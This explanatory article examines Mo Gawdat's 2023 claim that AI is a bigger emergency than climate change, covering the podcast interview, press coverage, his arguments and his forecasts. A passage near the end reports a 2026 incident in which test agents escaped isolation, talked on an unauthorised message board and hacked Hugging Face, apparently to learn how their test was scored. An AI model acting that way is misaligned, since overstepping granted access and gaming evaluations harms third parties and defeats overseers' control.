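# Mo Gawdat's claim that AI is a more urgent emergency than climate change

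## What did Gawdat say about AI and climate change, and how was it reported?

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian entrepreneur who spent about eleven years at Google and now writes and lectures on happiness and artificial intelligence. In a podcast interview from 1 June 2023, he said that AI was "beyond an emergency" and "bigger than climate change". He also made a narrower claim, referred to here as the two-year claim, that AI was more likely than climate change to cause a disruption affecting the whole planet within the next two years. News sites began to quote him the same day.

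Gawdat worked more in business than in research. According to the listing for The Diary of a CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023), he started as a systems engineer at IBM in Egypt, sold technology for NCR from Abu Dhabi, spent seven and a half years at Microsoft and joined Google in 2007 to build its business in emerging markets. In 2013 he moved to Google X, the company's laboratory for long-shot projects such as self-driving cars, and later became its chief business officer. He left in 2018. He wrote his first book, *Solve for Happy* (2017), in response to the death of his son Ali. His second, *Scary Smart* (2021), was about AI. In a piece for his publisher, *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, he summarized the book's argument that nobody can prevent AI, so people have to set it on the right path while it is young, as they would raise a child.

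He traces his alarm to an experiment at Google X, in which a group of robotic arms learned by trial and error to pick up children's toys. One Friday a single arm lifted a yellow ball, and by Monday every arm could do it. The arms then took two days to master the other toys according to Hugo Rifkind's 2021 profile in The Times, but a couple of weeks according to Gawdat in a 2023 podcast episode, Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat*. He talks from memory and in round figures, which matters when a headline is based on one spoken sentence of his.

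Two terms recur in the debate: artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential risk. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Gawdat's accounts of it vary. In the June 2023 interview he described many specialised neural networks joining into one or several brains, each "massively more intelligent than humans", whereas Fortune (2025) reported a milder prediction, that AGI will be better than most humans at everything. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, though Gawdat uses "existential" more loosely.

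### The interview

*The Diary of a CEO* is a long-form interview show hosted by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. Gawdat had been on it twice before. Palmer reported for Euronews, in *'Hold off from having kids...'*, that Bartlett had also appointed Gawdat chief AI officer of his marketing agency, Flight Story. The episode ran for almost two hours, and Bartlett introduced it as probably the most important he had recorded.

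The host opened by asking why the subject should matter to someone who had just clicked on the episode. In the full transcript, The Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Gawdat compares AI to climate change in the first lines of his answer. He called AI "the most existential debate and challenge humanity will ever face" and said it was "bigger than climate change, way bigger than COVID". He said the change would come in 2025 and 2026, rather than in 2040.

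Asked whether AI was an emergency, Gawdat answered, "I don't like the word," and said, "It is an urgency." He said a point of no return was approaching, and the quicker people responded, the better placed they would be. If they panicked, he said, they would "repeat COVID all over again". This is urgency in the strict sense of how much is lost by delaying action, which is separate from how soon the harm arrives. Gawdat blurred the two by also giving dates.

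Bartlett kept returning to the word "emergency", which Gawdat had declined to use. After Gawdat proposed taxing AI businesses at 98 per cent, Bartlett said this sounded like an emergency. Gawdat replied with a comparison to Tetris, where one badly placed block does not end the game but makes the end a matter of time. Bartlett later defended the word. He had read that companies facing a disruptive rival should stage a crisis, because people carry on as before until they see what they stand to lose, and he doubted that anyone would act on AI without feeling an emergency. "This is why they call it the climate emergency," he said. Gawdat did not take up the comparison with climate change, but he agreed that people should go out and protest.

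"I'm not afraid of the machines," Gawdat told Bartlett. "The biggest threat facing humanity today is humanity in the age of the machines." He had in mind companies and governments racing to beat one another, and people out for quick money, such as an influencer who had earned about $70,000 in a week from an AI copy of herself. He put the chance of killer robots hunting people in the streets at zero. He gave the same figure, "at least not in the next 50, 60, 100 years", for an AI destroying people by accident while pursuing some other aim and for one removing them as pests. He thought that people using AI would do the damage first, so by "the most existential debate" he did not mean that he expected machines to exterminate humanity.

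The passage that most of the press quoted came late in the conversation, during a discussion of climate change. Bartlett was explaining why people neglect the issue, and described an anonymous poll he had run in which most respondents chose a thousand pounds over preventing a year's carbon emissions from every private jet. He asked how anyone could get people to look past their immediate needs, on climate or on AI. Gawdat suggested giving them the certainty that "we're all screwed". Bartlett said again that it sounded like an emergency, and this time Gawdat agreed. He still did not want to call it a panic, but he said it was "beyond an emergency", "the biggest thing we need to do today" and "bigger than climate change, believe it or not". He then narrowed the comparison to the likelihood of "something incredibly disruptive happening within the next two years" on a scale that would affect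 the entire planet, which he said was "definitely larger with AI than it is with climate change".

"Bigger than climate change" has no time frame and reads as a ranking of the two problems overall. The two-year claim is only about the odds of one kind of event in a short period. Gawdat offered it as support for the ranking, but it isn't enough on its own, because someone could accept it and still think that climate change will do far more harm by the end of the century. A report that quotes only one of the two statements gives readers a different claim from the one he made.

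Elsewhere in the interview, Gawdat in effect ranked AI even further above climate change as a threat. While listing outcomes that might count as lucky, he recalled an idea he attributed to Elon Musk, in which climate change wrecks the world's infrastructure and AI disappears along with it. He called this more favourable than continuing towards an existential threat. Yet he also hoped that developers would build AI to help everyone "overcome global climate change".

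Towards the end, Gawdat softened his message, saying that AI was no more certain to threaten him than a car was to hit him on his way out of the building. He advised people without children to "wait a couple of years". When Bartlett asked whether that was because of AI, Gawdat said the reason was bigger than AI, and that economics, geopolitics and global warming had combined with it into a "perfect storm". By then he was also using Bartlett's word "emergency", saying that the world was reaching a point where "we absolutely have a sense of emergency".

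### The exact words

Quotations from the interview differ slightly. At the opening, the transcript has "It's bigger than climate change", while AI Magazine (2023) printed "This is bigger than climate change". Near the end, Gawdat introduces the two-year claim with a condition, which the transcript gives as "if you just assume the speed of worsening of events". The magazine Fortune, in *The former chief business officer at Google's moonshot division...*, has "watch" instead of "assume". The difference matters a little, because "watch" suggests the worsening is visible, whereas "assume" makes it a premise. Business Insider's *A former Google exec warned about the dangers of AI* (2023) left the condition out. Business Insider and the transcript agree word for word on the two-year claim itself, and Fortune's version is only three words shorter, so the wording is about as certain as that of a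 spoken remark can be.

### The news of spring 2023

The interview came out when warnings about AI were already common in the news. OpenAI had launched the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and Google had followed with Bard in March. That same month, an open letter signed by Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak called for a six-month pause on developing AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In early May, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar comparison to Gawdat's, which Daniel (2023) reported for Fortune in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says...*.

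Later in May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that many AI researchers and executives signed. It called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement doesn't mention climate change, but it names those two risks only as examples and doesn't rank climate change lower. Unlike the signers, Gawdat ranked AI above another danger. He also thought machines were very unlikely to cause extinction by themselves, which was the risk the signers warned about. AI Magazine nonetheless presented him as adding his voice to theirs.

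Gawdat told Bartlett that the immediate risks were "so much higher" and should come first, which put him closer to some critics of the extinction debate. Two weeks after the interview, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the debate over extinction by a superintelligent AGI "an absurd use of our time" in remarks published by Fortune (2023). He asked for attention to present risks, such as large numbers of convincing fake accounts on social media. But Gomez wanted a calmer debate, while Gawdat was urging people to protest in the streets.

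### What the press kept and what it dropped

The word "emergency" in the headlines came from the podcast, which titled the interview "EMERGENCY EPISODE". Three news reports that followed did not mention that Gawdat had said he disliked the word.

| Report | Leads on | Two-year limit | Dislike of "emergency" | Fears people more than machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | AI against climate change | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
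| Fortune | Regulating AI | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Palmer (Euronews) | Delaying children | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Business Insider published on the day of release and put both "beyond an emergency" and "bigger than climate change" in its headline. Its summary combined the two, reporting that Gawdat had said AI was "a bigger emergency than climate change". He had not used that phrase, which turns two loosely connected sentences into a formal ranking. The article was otherwise careful. It quoted the two-year claim in full, repeated the time limit in a picture caption and described the 98 per cent tax. But it did not report that the danger Gawdat chiefly feared was human conduct.

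Fortune's headline attached "beyond an emergency" to the need for regulation. The transcript partly supports that reading, though it looks like a stretch. Gawdat was answering a question about how to make people act, and he immediately went on to the biggest thing "we need to do". Lower down, the article gave the climate comparison with its time limit, and it also quoted his line about not being afraid of the machines. In a separate interview, he told Fortune that regulation would be hard because no country wants to hold back alone. The article wrongly placed him among those calling for a halt to AI experiments. He had told Bartlett that neither the open letter nor stopping AI would work, and that he wanted to make AI expensive to slow development and pay for the damage.

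Euronews left out Gawdat's claim that AI is a more urgent emergency than climate change. Palmer's article opened with a quotation in which Gawdat says the risks are "so bad" that people who are not yet parents should hold off having children. That sentence is not in the transcript, where his advice is more tentative ("maybe wait a couple of years") and is based on the whole "perfect storm". Palmer did quote the storm passage, so the article presented climate change as one of several reasons to wait, equal to AI. Readers of Euronews and Business Insider would have formed nearly opposite ideas of how Gawdat related the two problems, each with some basis in what he said.

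AI Magazine returned to the interview in its August issue, quoting the opening lines and describing them as "sweeping the internet". It was the only one of these publications to highlight his warning against panic and the lesson he drew from COVID.

### Other occasions

By then Gawdat had been warning about AI for nearly two years, usually by comparing it to the pandemic. Around the publication of *Scary Smart* he told the hosts of a podcast, *Scary Smart. The Future of Artificial Intelligence. Mo Gawdat*, that "AI is the real pandemic". In RNZ's *Former Google executive warns about AI's threat to mankind* (2021), a New Zealand radio interview, he complained that people talked about Covid, football and politics while "nobody's talking about" the end of the world as they knew it. Climate change does not come up in that interview or in Rifkind's long profile, and in the piece for his publisher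 the environment appears mainly as a reason not to buy a new iPhone.

Later in 2023, on Young and Profiting, he called AI "the biggest event happening in today's world" and likened people who ignored it to customers sitting in a café as a hurricane approaches. He also repeated that existential risks were "less probable" than immediate ones. In another later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Mo Gawdat Discusses*, he discussed a list of troubles that included geopolitics, climate and economics and said that "all of them is one problem", which is hard to reconcile with ranking one above another.

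Gawdat therefore seems to have made the comparison with climate change in a single conversation, which the press has requoted in most later reports of it. The audience was large enough to account for the spread. Gawdat's website quotes Bartlett in Forbes as saying that Apple named the episode the most shared of 2023 in its region. When Gawdat returned to the show in August 2025, for The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), Bartlett began by recalling their conversation two years earlier. Gawdat's website also advertises *Chasing Utopia*, a 2026 documentary about him and AI, with a line from The Times that draws another climate parallel, calling it the AI equivalent of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about global warming.

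## Why does he put AI ahead of climate change?

Gawdat never set out his reasons for the ranking in one place, but spread them across the June 2023 conversation with Bartlett and a second interview that year, Young and Profiting's *Ex-Google Officer Mo Gawdat Warns About the Dangers of AI*, where climate change comes up only in passing. He argues that the danger from AI is growing faster than the danger from climate change, that competition keeps anyone from slowing AI down, that governments can regulate it only while people are still smarter than it is, and that people using AI will do damage long before any machine acts on its own.

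Much of his reasoning comes from three predictions that he calls the three inevitables: nobody will stop AI, it will become far smarter than people, and bad things will happen. He later added a hopeful fourth, that sufficiently intelligent machines will choose to protect life. He told Bartlett that the fourth appears at the end of *Scary Smart*, but told Hala Taha, host of Young and Profiting, that he had left it out because the world was not ready for it.

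### Speed

The two-year claim depends on how fast events are getting worse. Gawdat's evidence for AI is mostly about how fast machines learn. He told Bartlett that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than the model before it, after only months of work, and that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155. He said another step of that size would raise its IQ to about 1,600, and that by 2045 machines would be a billion times smarter than people. The arithmetic means little, because an IQ score only places someone relative to other people, with 100 as the average. But he didn't need these numbers to show that models were improving within months.

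A better reason to expect acceleration is that AI can help build AI. Gawdat says everyone he knew in the field had agreed to keep AI off the open internet, not to teach it to write code, and not to let AI systems give instructions to other AI systems. By 2023 developers had broken all three rules. He told Bartlett that a person might prompt a chatbot 200 times a day, while agents (programs that act on their own) could do so two million times an hour. He compared the result to a nuclear bomb that can build other nuclear bombs when he spoke to Taha.

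Some of his figures change between interviews. He said on The Diary of a CEO that ChatGPT makes programmers' code two and a half times better in 25 per cent of cases, but on Young and Profiting that it makes 75 per cent of the code two and a half times faster. He gave neither host a rate for climate change, so he was comparing two speeds with figures only for AI.

### Why rivals keep going

Speed would matter less if the people building AI could agree to slow down, but Gawdat thinks they can't because they don't trust one another. He calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by continuing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all paused. Google can overtake Meta if only Meta pauses, and loses ground if only Google pauses, so Google continues in either case. Meta has the same incentive. Gawdat extends this to the United States and China,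 and adds that a country whose AI could seize its rivals' nuclear arsenals would have won outright.

His main example is the response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter the Future of Life Institute published in March of that year. Gawdat told Bartlett that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, had immediately replied, "I cannot stop." He gave Taha a longer version, in which Pichai also worried about two children writing code in a garage in Singapore and about his duty to shareholders.

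Pichai's own words were milder than Gawdat's paraphrase. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, quoted his reply to a podcast host who had asked why he couldn't just email his engineers: "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai added that there was no way to do it effectively without governments. Gawdat conveyed the distrust but left out the role of governments.

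The letter had proposed the same way out. It called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. This is the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, since each party can safely hold back if it can see that the others are doing so and if someone punishes cheats. The objection about children in a garage is weak, because the letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4, which take far more computing power than a child has. Gawdat himself told Taha that everyone could stop if everyone agreed to, by having a cup of coffee in the morning instead of writing code. His first "inevitable" is therefore a forecast that the parties won't trust each other enough to stop. His reason is that countries can detect a nuclear test anywhere in the world but have no equivalent for AI.

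The dilemma is a weak reason to put AI above climate change, though, because climate change has the same structure. Each country gains from burning cheap fossil fuel whatever the others do. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, took weak cooperation on climate as a bad sign for global rules on AI. Pichai was more hopeful when he compared the two problems in his 2023 interview. He expected people to come together over time to deal with AI because, like climate change, it affects everyone.

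### The point of no return

Gawdat argued that AI differs from climate change because the chance to regulate it runs out. He told Bartlett that governments can make rules for AI until it is smarter than they are, but "you can't regulate an angry teenager". He told Fortune that lawmakers had to act before AI "becomes too smart to be regulated", and that he feared countries would start drafting rules only after the first serious harm. Computer scientists had long assumed that they would solve the control problem, which is how to make a system more intelligent than its makers follow their wishes. Gawdat thought this was arrogant. He roughly estimated that 98 per cent of the past decade's investment had gone into making AI more capable, and very little into controlling it.

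This step most strongly supports the claim of urgency, because a government that waits too long loses its chance. But Gawdat is inconsistent about when the chance ends. In the Bartlett interview, the angry teenager is an AI that has left home and can't be brought back. In the other interview, the teenage stage follows the present infancy and lasts until about 2037. Humans still partly control AI during that stage, and the danger is that the wrong humans may be in control. He also told Bartlett both that the point of no return was getting closer and that developers had already made the fatal mistake.

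Gawdat thinks the dangerous period is the one before machines take charge, when AI is powerful and people still direct it. He expects machines to improve life from the 2040s, and told Bartlett that "we're all going to be fine" once they are in charge. By contrast, many people who warn about losing control of AI think the loss would be permanent and possibly fatal.

### Harm from people using AI

Gawdat told Taha that he had three main worries about the near future, but he listed four. The first was that people would lose their jobs to others who use AI, since one person with the right skills could do the work of ten. Another was concentration of power. He said landlords had once grown richer than the peasants who worked their fields, and factory owners later grew richer than shoemakers, and that a few companies would now own the "digital soil". He also feared "the end of truth" as faked images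 and videos spread, and wanted governments to make it a crime to publish AI-generated content without labelling it. The last worry was AI in the wrong hands, though he admitted that the wrong hands were hard to define, because Americans would point to the Chinese and Russians, and Russians to the Americans.

None of these harms requires a machine with aims of its own, or even one smarter than a person, so this part of his case could hold even if his predictions about superintelligence failed. This also explains why he was willing to talk about a period as short as two years.

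### How climate change enters his thinking

Gawdat treats climate change mainly as a symptom of limited intelligence. He told Bartlett that people are clever enough to build a machine that flies them to Sydney to surf, but not clever enough to build one that doesn't "burn the planet in the process". He described a scale to Taha in which the least intelligent people damage the planet without noticing, smarter ones know they are doing it, still smarter ones try to stop, and the smartest try to reverse it. He extends this scale beyond humans to reach his fourth inevitable, an AI that protects both people and wildlife. If he is right, AI deserves priority partly because a good outcome would also help solve climate change.

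His own account of the AI race counts against this. He thinks Google's managers are trapped in the race despite their intelligence, and countries that burn coal are in much the same position. Gawdat partly concedes the point. He told Taha that "the system" might be pushing people who knowingly do damage, and told Bartlett that when intelligent people don't care, the fault lies in their values. A more intelligent machine would not necessarily have better values, and Gawdat had earlier quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that nobody has a way of making sure AI will have people's best interests in mind.

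In the "perfect storm", climate change is one of several pressures, and AI is not ranked above the others. In the scenario Gawdat credits to Musk, climate change is almost useful because it halts AI. Gawdat said that an economic crisis could also halt it. When Bartlett objected that this would only slow AI down, Gawdat agreed, because someone would eventually remember the "sorcery" of 2023 and rebuild it. By that reasoning, a climate disaster would also only delay AI.

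### His remedies

Gawdat first proposed taxing AI businesses at 98 per cent, then later in the interview at 70 or 80. The money would go to people who lost their jobs, or to research into keeping AI safe. Bartlett replied that developers would move to Dubai. Gawdat agreed and asked, "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" He added that companies would simply call their products something other than AI.

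His other remedy is for ordinary users to behave as "good parents". The idea goes back to the robotic arms at Google X, which he described to Rifkind as very fast children watching how people behave. He thinks that AI will learn its values from the people it deals with, and that it will be enough if 1 per cent of them set a good example. His advice in the piece for his publisher included not clicking on recommended content, avoiding deepfakes and letting irrelevant advertisements run so that they use up the advertiser's budget. This makes sense for recommendation systems, which adjust to what people click on, but is less convincing for chatbots, because their developers decide which conversations and ratings to train them on.

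By the end of the interview he admitted that good parenting "doesn't fix the big picture" of humans being the threat.

### What the two-year claim can support

The argument conflates three properties of a threat. Severity is the total harm the threat would do if it came about. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, breaks down the similar idea of scale into how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Tractability is how far people can reduce the threat by steps they know how to take. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, also from 80,000 Hours, measures it as the share of the remaining problem that would disappear if people doubled their efforts. Urgency, again, is how much harm delay adds.

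The two-year claim is only about near-term odds and does not include any measurement of them. An invented example shows how little can be concluded from it. In the example, the units of harm are arbitrary, and expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 20% chance of 10 units | 2% chance of 10 units |
| Following decades | No harm | 90% chance of 100 units |
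| Expected harm, first two years | 2 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm, whole period | 2 | About 90 |

Threat A is ten times as likely to strike within two years, so Gawdat's statement would be true of it, but Threat B still does about 45 times as much expected harm overall. Gawdat would reasonably object that AI is not like Threat A, since he expects trouble from it until at least 2037. The ranking then depends on how much harm AI does after the first two years. In the example, A would need to do about 88 more units of expected harm to match B, and Gawdat gave no estimate of AI's later harm to compare with that of climate change.

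### Why a late harm can need early action

Someone might accept these numbers and still put Threat A first. A harm due next year needs attention now, whereas people can wait to deal with one that is decades away, and will probably have more money and better knowledge by then. This is sensible as long as they can still prevent the later harm after waiting.

With carbon dioxide they may not be able to. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, and warming depends on the total people have emitted over time. Each year of delay adds to that total, and nobody has an easy way to reduce it.

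Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate tipping points*, put this into a formula in 2019. They defined an emergency as

E = p × D × τ / T

where p is the probability of a bad outcome, D is the damage, τ is the time needed to react and T is the time left in which to intervene. The ratio τ/T is their measure of urgency. If it is greater than one, the response will come too late, even if the damage itself is centuries away.

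Their figures show how this can happen. The world could emit about 500 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, but it was emitting over 40 billion a year. That left around twelve years at the same rate, while reaching net zero would take at least thirty, so the ratio for this target was already about 2.4. Much of the harm would arrive far later. Lenton and colleagues thought the world might already have committed future generations to around ten metres of sea-level rise over thousands of years. The speed of the rise would still depend on emissions, because the ice could take ten thousand years to respond at 1.5°C but less than a thousand above 2°C.

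Climate change also has points of no return. Global Tipping Points' *Key messages* (2023) warns that the world may cross some of them while it is still organising emergency action.

The formula also suits Gawdat's case better than his two-year claim does. For AI, τ is the time governments need to agree on rules and T is the time until AI outgrows them. Gawdat told Taha he expected AI to overtake people at everything by 2027. That left about four years, and governments have reached few international agreements on powerful technologies that fast. If he was right about the date, AI was urgent in the same sense as climate change, and possibly more so.

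Delay only matters, however, if governments could do something useful in the meantime. If nobody can stop AI, and taxes drive it abroad, they lose little by waiting. Gawdat answers that people can still influence what kind of AI they get, so the urgency of his case depends heavily on remedies that he himself doubted. Geoffrey Hinton, who made a similar comparison a month earlier, started from this difficulty. Daniel quoted him as saying of AI, "It's not at all clear what you should do." This uncertainty makes AI more frightening than a problem with a known solution, but it also makes an emergency response harder to define.

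### "Most existential", at almost no risk of extinction

Gawdat calls AI the "most existential" challenge, but he puts the chance of machine-led extinction at zero for the next 50 to 100 years. These claims seem to conflict if "existential" has its usual meaning.

His reason for the zero is that people would cause a disaster first. If a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons, for example, a frightened rival might start a war before the AI did anything. He also told Taha that machine-led extinction was not worth discussing because "we may not make it that far" and that talk of it distracted from more immediate dangers.

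This argument is about the order of events, and it can't justify "zero per cent" by itself. If humanity might get through the dangerous years, as Gawdat plainly hopes, then what the machines do afterwards still matters. He can rule out a bad ending only if he is certain of the fourth inevitable. But he also told Bartlett that AI was approaching a "singularity", a point beyond which nobody can know which way things will go, so "very unlikely" would have fitted his views better.

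The two statements fit together if "existential" covers more than extinction by machines. Gawdat told Bartlett that it was "game over" for people's present way of life, meaning their jobs, their sense of purpose and their ability to tell what is true. He also called disasters led by humans "much more existential" than those led by machines. On this reading, AI is the greatest challenge because people will soon be able to do enormous damage with it and have little time to agree on limits.

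That is a coherent position, but it changes what he is comparing with climate change. Extinction would be worse than almost any amount of warming, but unemployment, faked videos and overly powerful companies might not be, and people could recover from them sooner than an ice sheet could regrow. Of the human-led harms he described, nuclear war could most clearly match climate change in severity, but he did not say how likely he thought it was.

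## Have his forecasts held, and what does he say now?

Most of Gawdat's dated forecasts from June 2023 came true late or not at all, although AI has since advanced quickly enough that their general direction looks right. He now expects the upheaval in 2027. He seems to have stopped making the comparison with climate change without withdrawing it.

### The forecasts of June 2023

All the forecasts below come from the interview with Bartlett on The Diary of a CEO.

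| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A planet-wide disruption is likelier from AI than from climate change | June 2025 | Impossible to score |
| AI will "redefine the way the world is" | 2025 or 2026 | Partly right |
| Furlough for people who lose work to AI | June 2024 | Wrong |
| A successor to GPT-4 | "Within a few months" | About two years late |
| The successor is ten times as capable | On release | Defensible on one measure |
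| The successor has an IQ of 1,600 | On release | Meaningless |

The two-year claim compares two probabilities, and a single outcome can't show which was higher. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of a planet-wide disruption by June 2025 at 10 per cent for AI and 1 per cent for climate change, and another had reversed the figures. If the two risks are independent, both forecasters gave the same chance of neither disruption happening, about 89 per cent (0.9 × 0.99), so two years without either are no reason to trust one forecaster over the other. Those two years count slightly against anyone who thought an AI disruption was likely, since a forecaster who gave it a 50 per cent chance would have put the chance of neither happening at only about 50 per cent. Gawdat gave no percentages, so it is unclear how much they count against him.

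He didn't define the event either. If "incredibly disruptive" means something like COVID, which changed daily life almost everywhere within weeks, neither AI nor climate change had caused such an event by June 2025. Under a looser definition, both had caused one. Hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots, and the International Coral Reef Initiative reported in April 2025 that heat had reached bleaching levels on 84 per cent of the world's reefs since the start of 2023.

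The furlough forecast was much more precise. During the pandemic, the British government paid most of the wages of employees whose companies had no work for them, and Gawdat expected "furlough with AI within the next year". No government had set up such a scheme by June 2024. He was more cautious about job losses in general, which he said might take one year or seven.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 26 months after the interview. Gawdat had said only that it "could be" a few months away, and he predicted a tenfold jump only if progress continued at the same pace. Whether GPT-5 was ten times as capable depends on the measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes.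 METR later put GPT-5's at 2 hours and 17 minutes, more than twenty times as long. Gawdat underestimated the jump on that measure, and GPT-5 arrived much later than he had suggested.

The IQ figure can't be defended in the same way. On the usual scale, where 15 points make one standard deviation, a score of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. No human population includes anyone near that level, so the score can't be calibrated. The scale also has no true zero, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 80. A model may also have seen the test questions in training, and its abilities are more uneven than a person's, so a high score on puzzles is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

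### The climate record

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, combines several temperature datasets into one estimate for each year. It put 2023 at 1.45°C above the average for 1850–1900, which stands in for pre-industrial times. Its estimate for 2024 was 1.55°C, the first above 1.5°C for a calendar year. The margin of error was 0.13°C either way, so the true figure may have been just under 1.5°C. The estimate for 2025 was 1.44°C, and there is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. A single year above 1.5°C doesn't breach the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal, because that refers to warming over decades.

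The tolls below come from governments and public agencies, except the one for Europe, which is a statistical estimate by the Barcelona Institute for Global Health.

| Date | Disaster | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Floods after Storm Daniel, Libya | At least 4,700 confirmed, about 8,000 missing |
| June 2024 | Heat during the pilgrimage to Mecca | 1,301 |
| Summer 2024 | Heat across Europe | About 62,800 |
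| September 2024 | Hurricane Helene, United States | About 250 |
| October 2024 | Floods around Valencia, Spain | More than 220 |
| January 2025 | Wildfires in Los Angeles | About 30 |
| November 2025 | Floods in Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Thailand | More than 1,500 |

Climate change is responsible for some of these deaths, but not all of them. Warming makes extreme heat more frequent and heavy rain heavier. But hot summers killed people before the climate warmed, and much of the death toll in Libya came from the collapse of two neglected dams above the city of Derna.

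None of these disasters disrupted the whole planet at once. Climate change does much of its damage through separate local events, so a test based on one global shock tends to miss that damage.

### What AI did before and after June 2025

AI caused nothing on that scale within Gawdat's two years. Perhaps the sharpest shock came in January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, then recovered within months. Some of the harms he had described appeared on a smaller scale. In early 2024, fraudsters used faked video of colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering company Arup into transferring about $25 million.

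Progress then sped up. METR's best result in March 2025 was a time horizon of about an hour, and in early 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with nearly two years at the earlier rate.

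These figures give Gawdat's argument about speed the measured rate for AI that it lacked. They don't show that events are worsening faster with AI than with climate change. METR mostly tests software tasks, and an AI with a longer time horizon can do good as well as harm. Human activity was warming the planet by about 0.27°C a decade, according to Forster and colleagues in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (2025). That rate can't be compared directly with a doubling of task length because the two have no common unit.

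The clearest alarm so far came in July 2026, 13 months after the two-year claim had expired. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

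The incident supports Gawdat's 2023 warnings about agents working with other agents and about putting AI on the open internet. It fits less well with his view that people will do the damage long before machines act on their own, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It was also a break-in at one company rather than a global disruption.

The evidence on jobs is larger in scale but harder to interpret. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

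The two organisations named AI only as a possible cause. The decline began less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganised their work around it, so something else probably started the decline. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic are obvious candidates. If AI has since become the cause, Gawdat was right about the harm, but furlough was the wrong remedy because it doesn't help people who never get hired.

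By June 2025, climate change had done far more measurable harm than AI. AI has changed much faster since, but no one has yet established what caused the missing jobs, which would be AI's largest harm if it were responsible. Gawdat's forecast of "2025, 2026" was too early for most people's daily lives. His looser estimate in the same interview, that the immediate risks were "three, four years away", has held up better.

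### From 2023 to a dark period in 2027

When Gawdat returned to The Diary of a CEO in August 2025, he said *Scary Smart* had been "shockingly accurate". In 2023 he had thought people could still change course, but now he believed a "short-term dystopia" was unavoidable. He expected it to last 12 to 15 years, with growing signs in 2026 and a "clear slip" in 2027. He blamed people rather than machines, and pointed to military spending, surveillance and a few owners of AI platforms who would try to hold on to their power.

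Gawdat weakened his case for urgency by saying that nobody can prevent a dystopia, but he was not consistent. Minutes later he said it was "completely within our hands" to stop AI from magnifying the evil that people do, and that he doubted only whether people were aware enough to stop it.

Bartlett objected that technology would also create new jobs. Gawdat called this "100% crap", just after saying that he was not sure about anything. Burleigh (2025) centred her Fortune report, *AI is gutting workforces*, on the phrase. When Bartlett pointed out that people had once found new uses for cheap coal, which made the coal industry grow, Gawdat challenged him to name one job that neither an AI nor a robot could do. Bartlett suggested running breathwork retreats, as his girlfriend does. Gawdat agreed that demand for human contact would grow, but asked who would pay for the retreats once the accountants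 who went on them had lost their jobs.

The question is a stronger argument than the insult, because new kinds of work need customers as well as workers. But Gawdat also predicted in the same interview that AI and robots would cut the cost of making almost everything to near zero. If prices fell that far, people could afford more on a lower income, and some would presumably pay for retreats. His argument holds only if wages collapse well before prices do, and he gave no reason why they would.

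He has also brought forward his date for AGI. He told Bartlett that in 2023 he had forecast it for 2027, but that he now expected it by 2026 at the latest. By June 2026 he was saying that AGI had already arrived and that 30 per cent of jobs would disappear by 2027, according to the description of his next appearance, The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026). For comparison, the 1.5 million missing American white-collar jobs are about 1 per cent of all US jobs.

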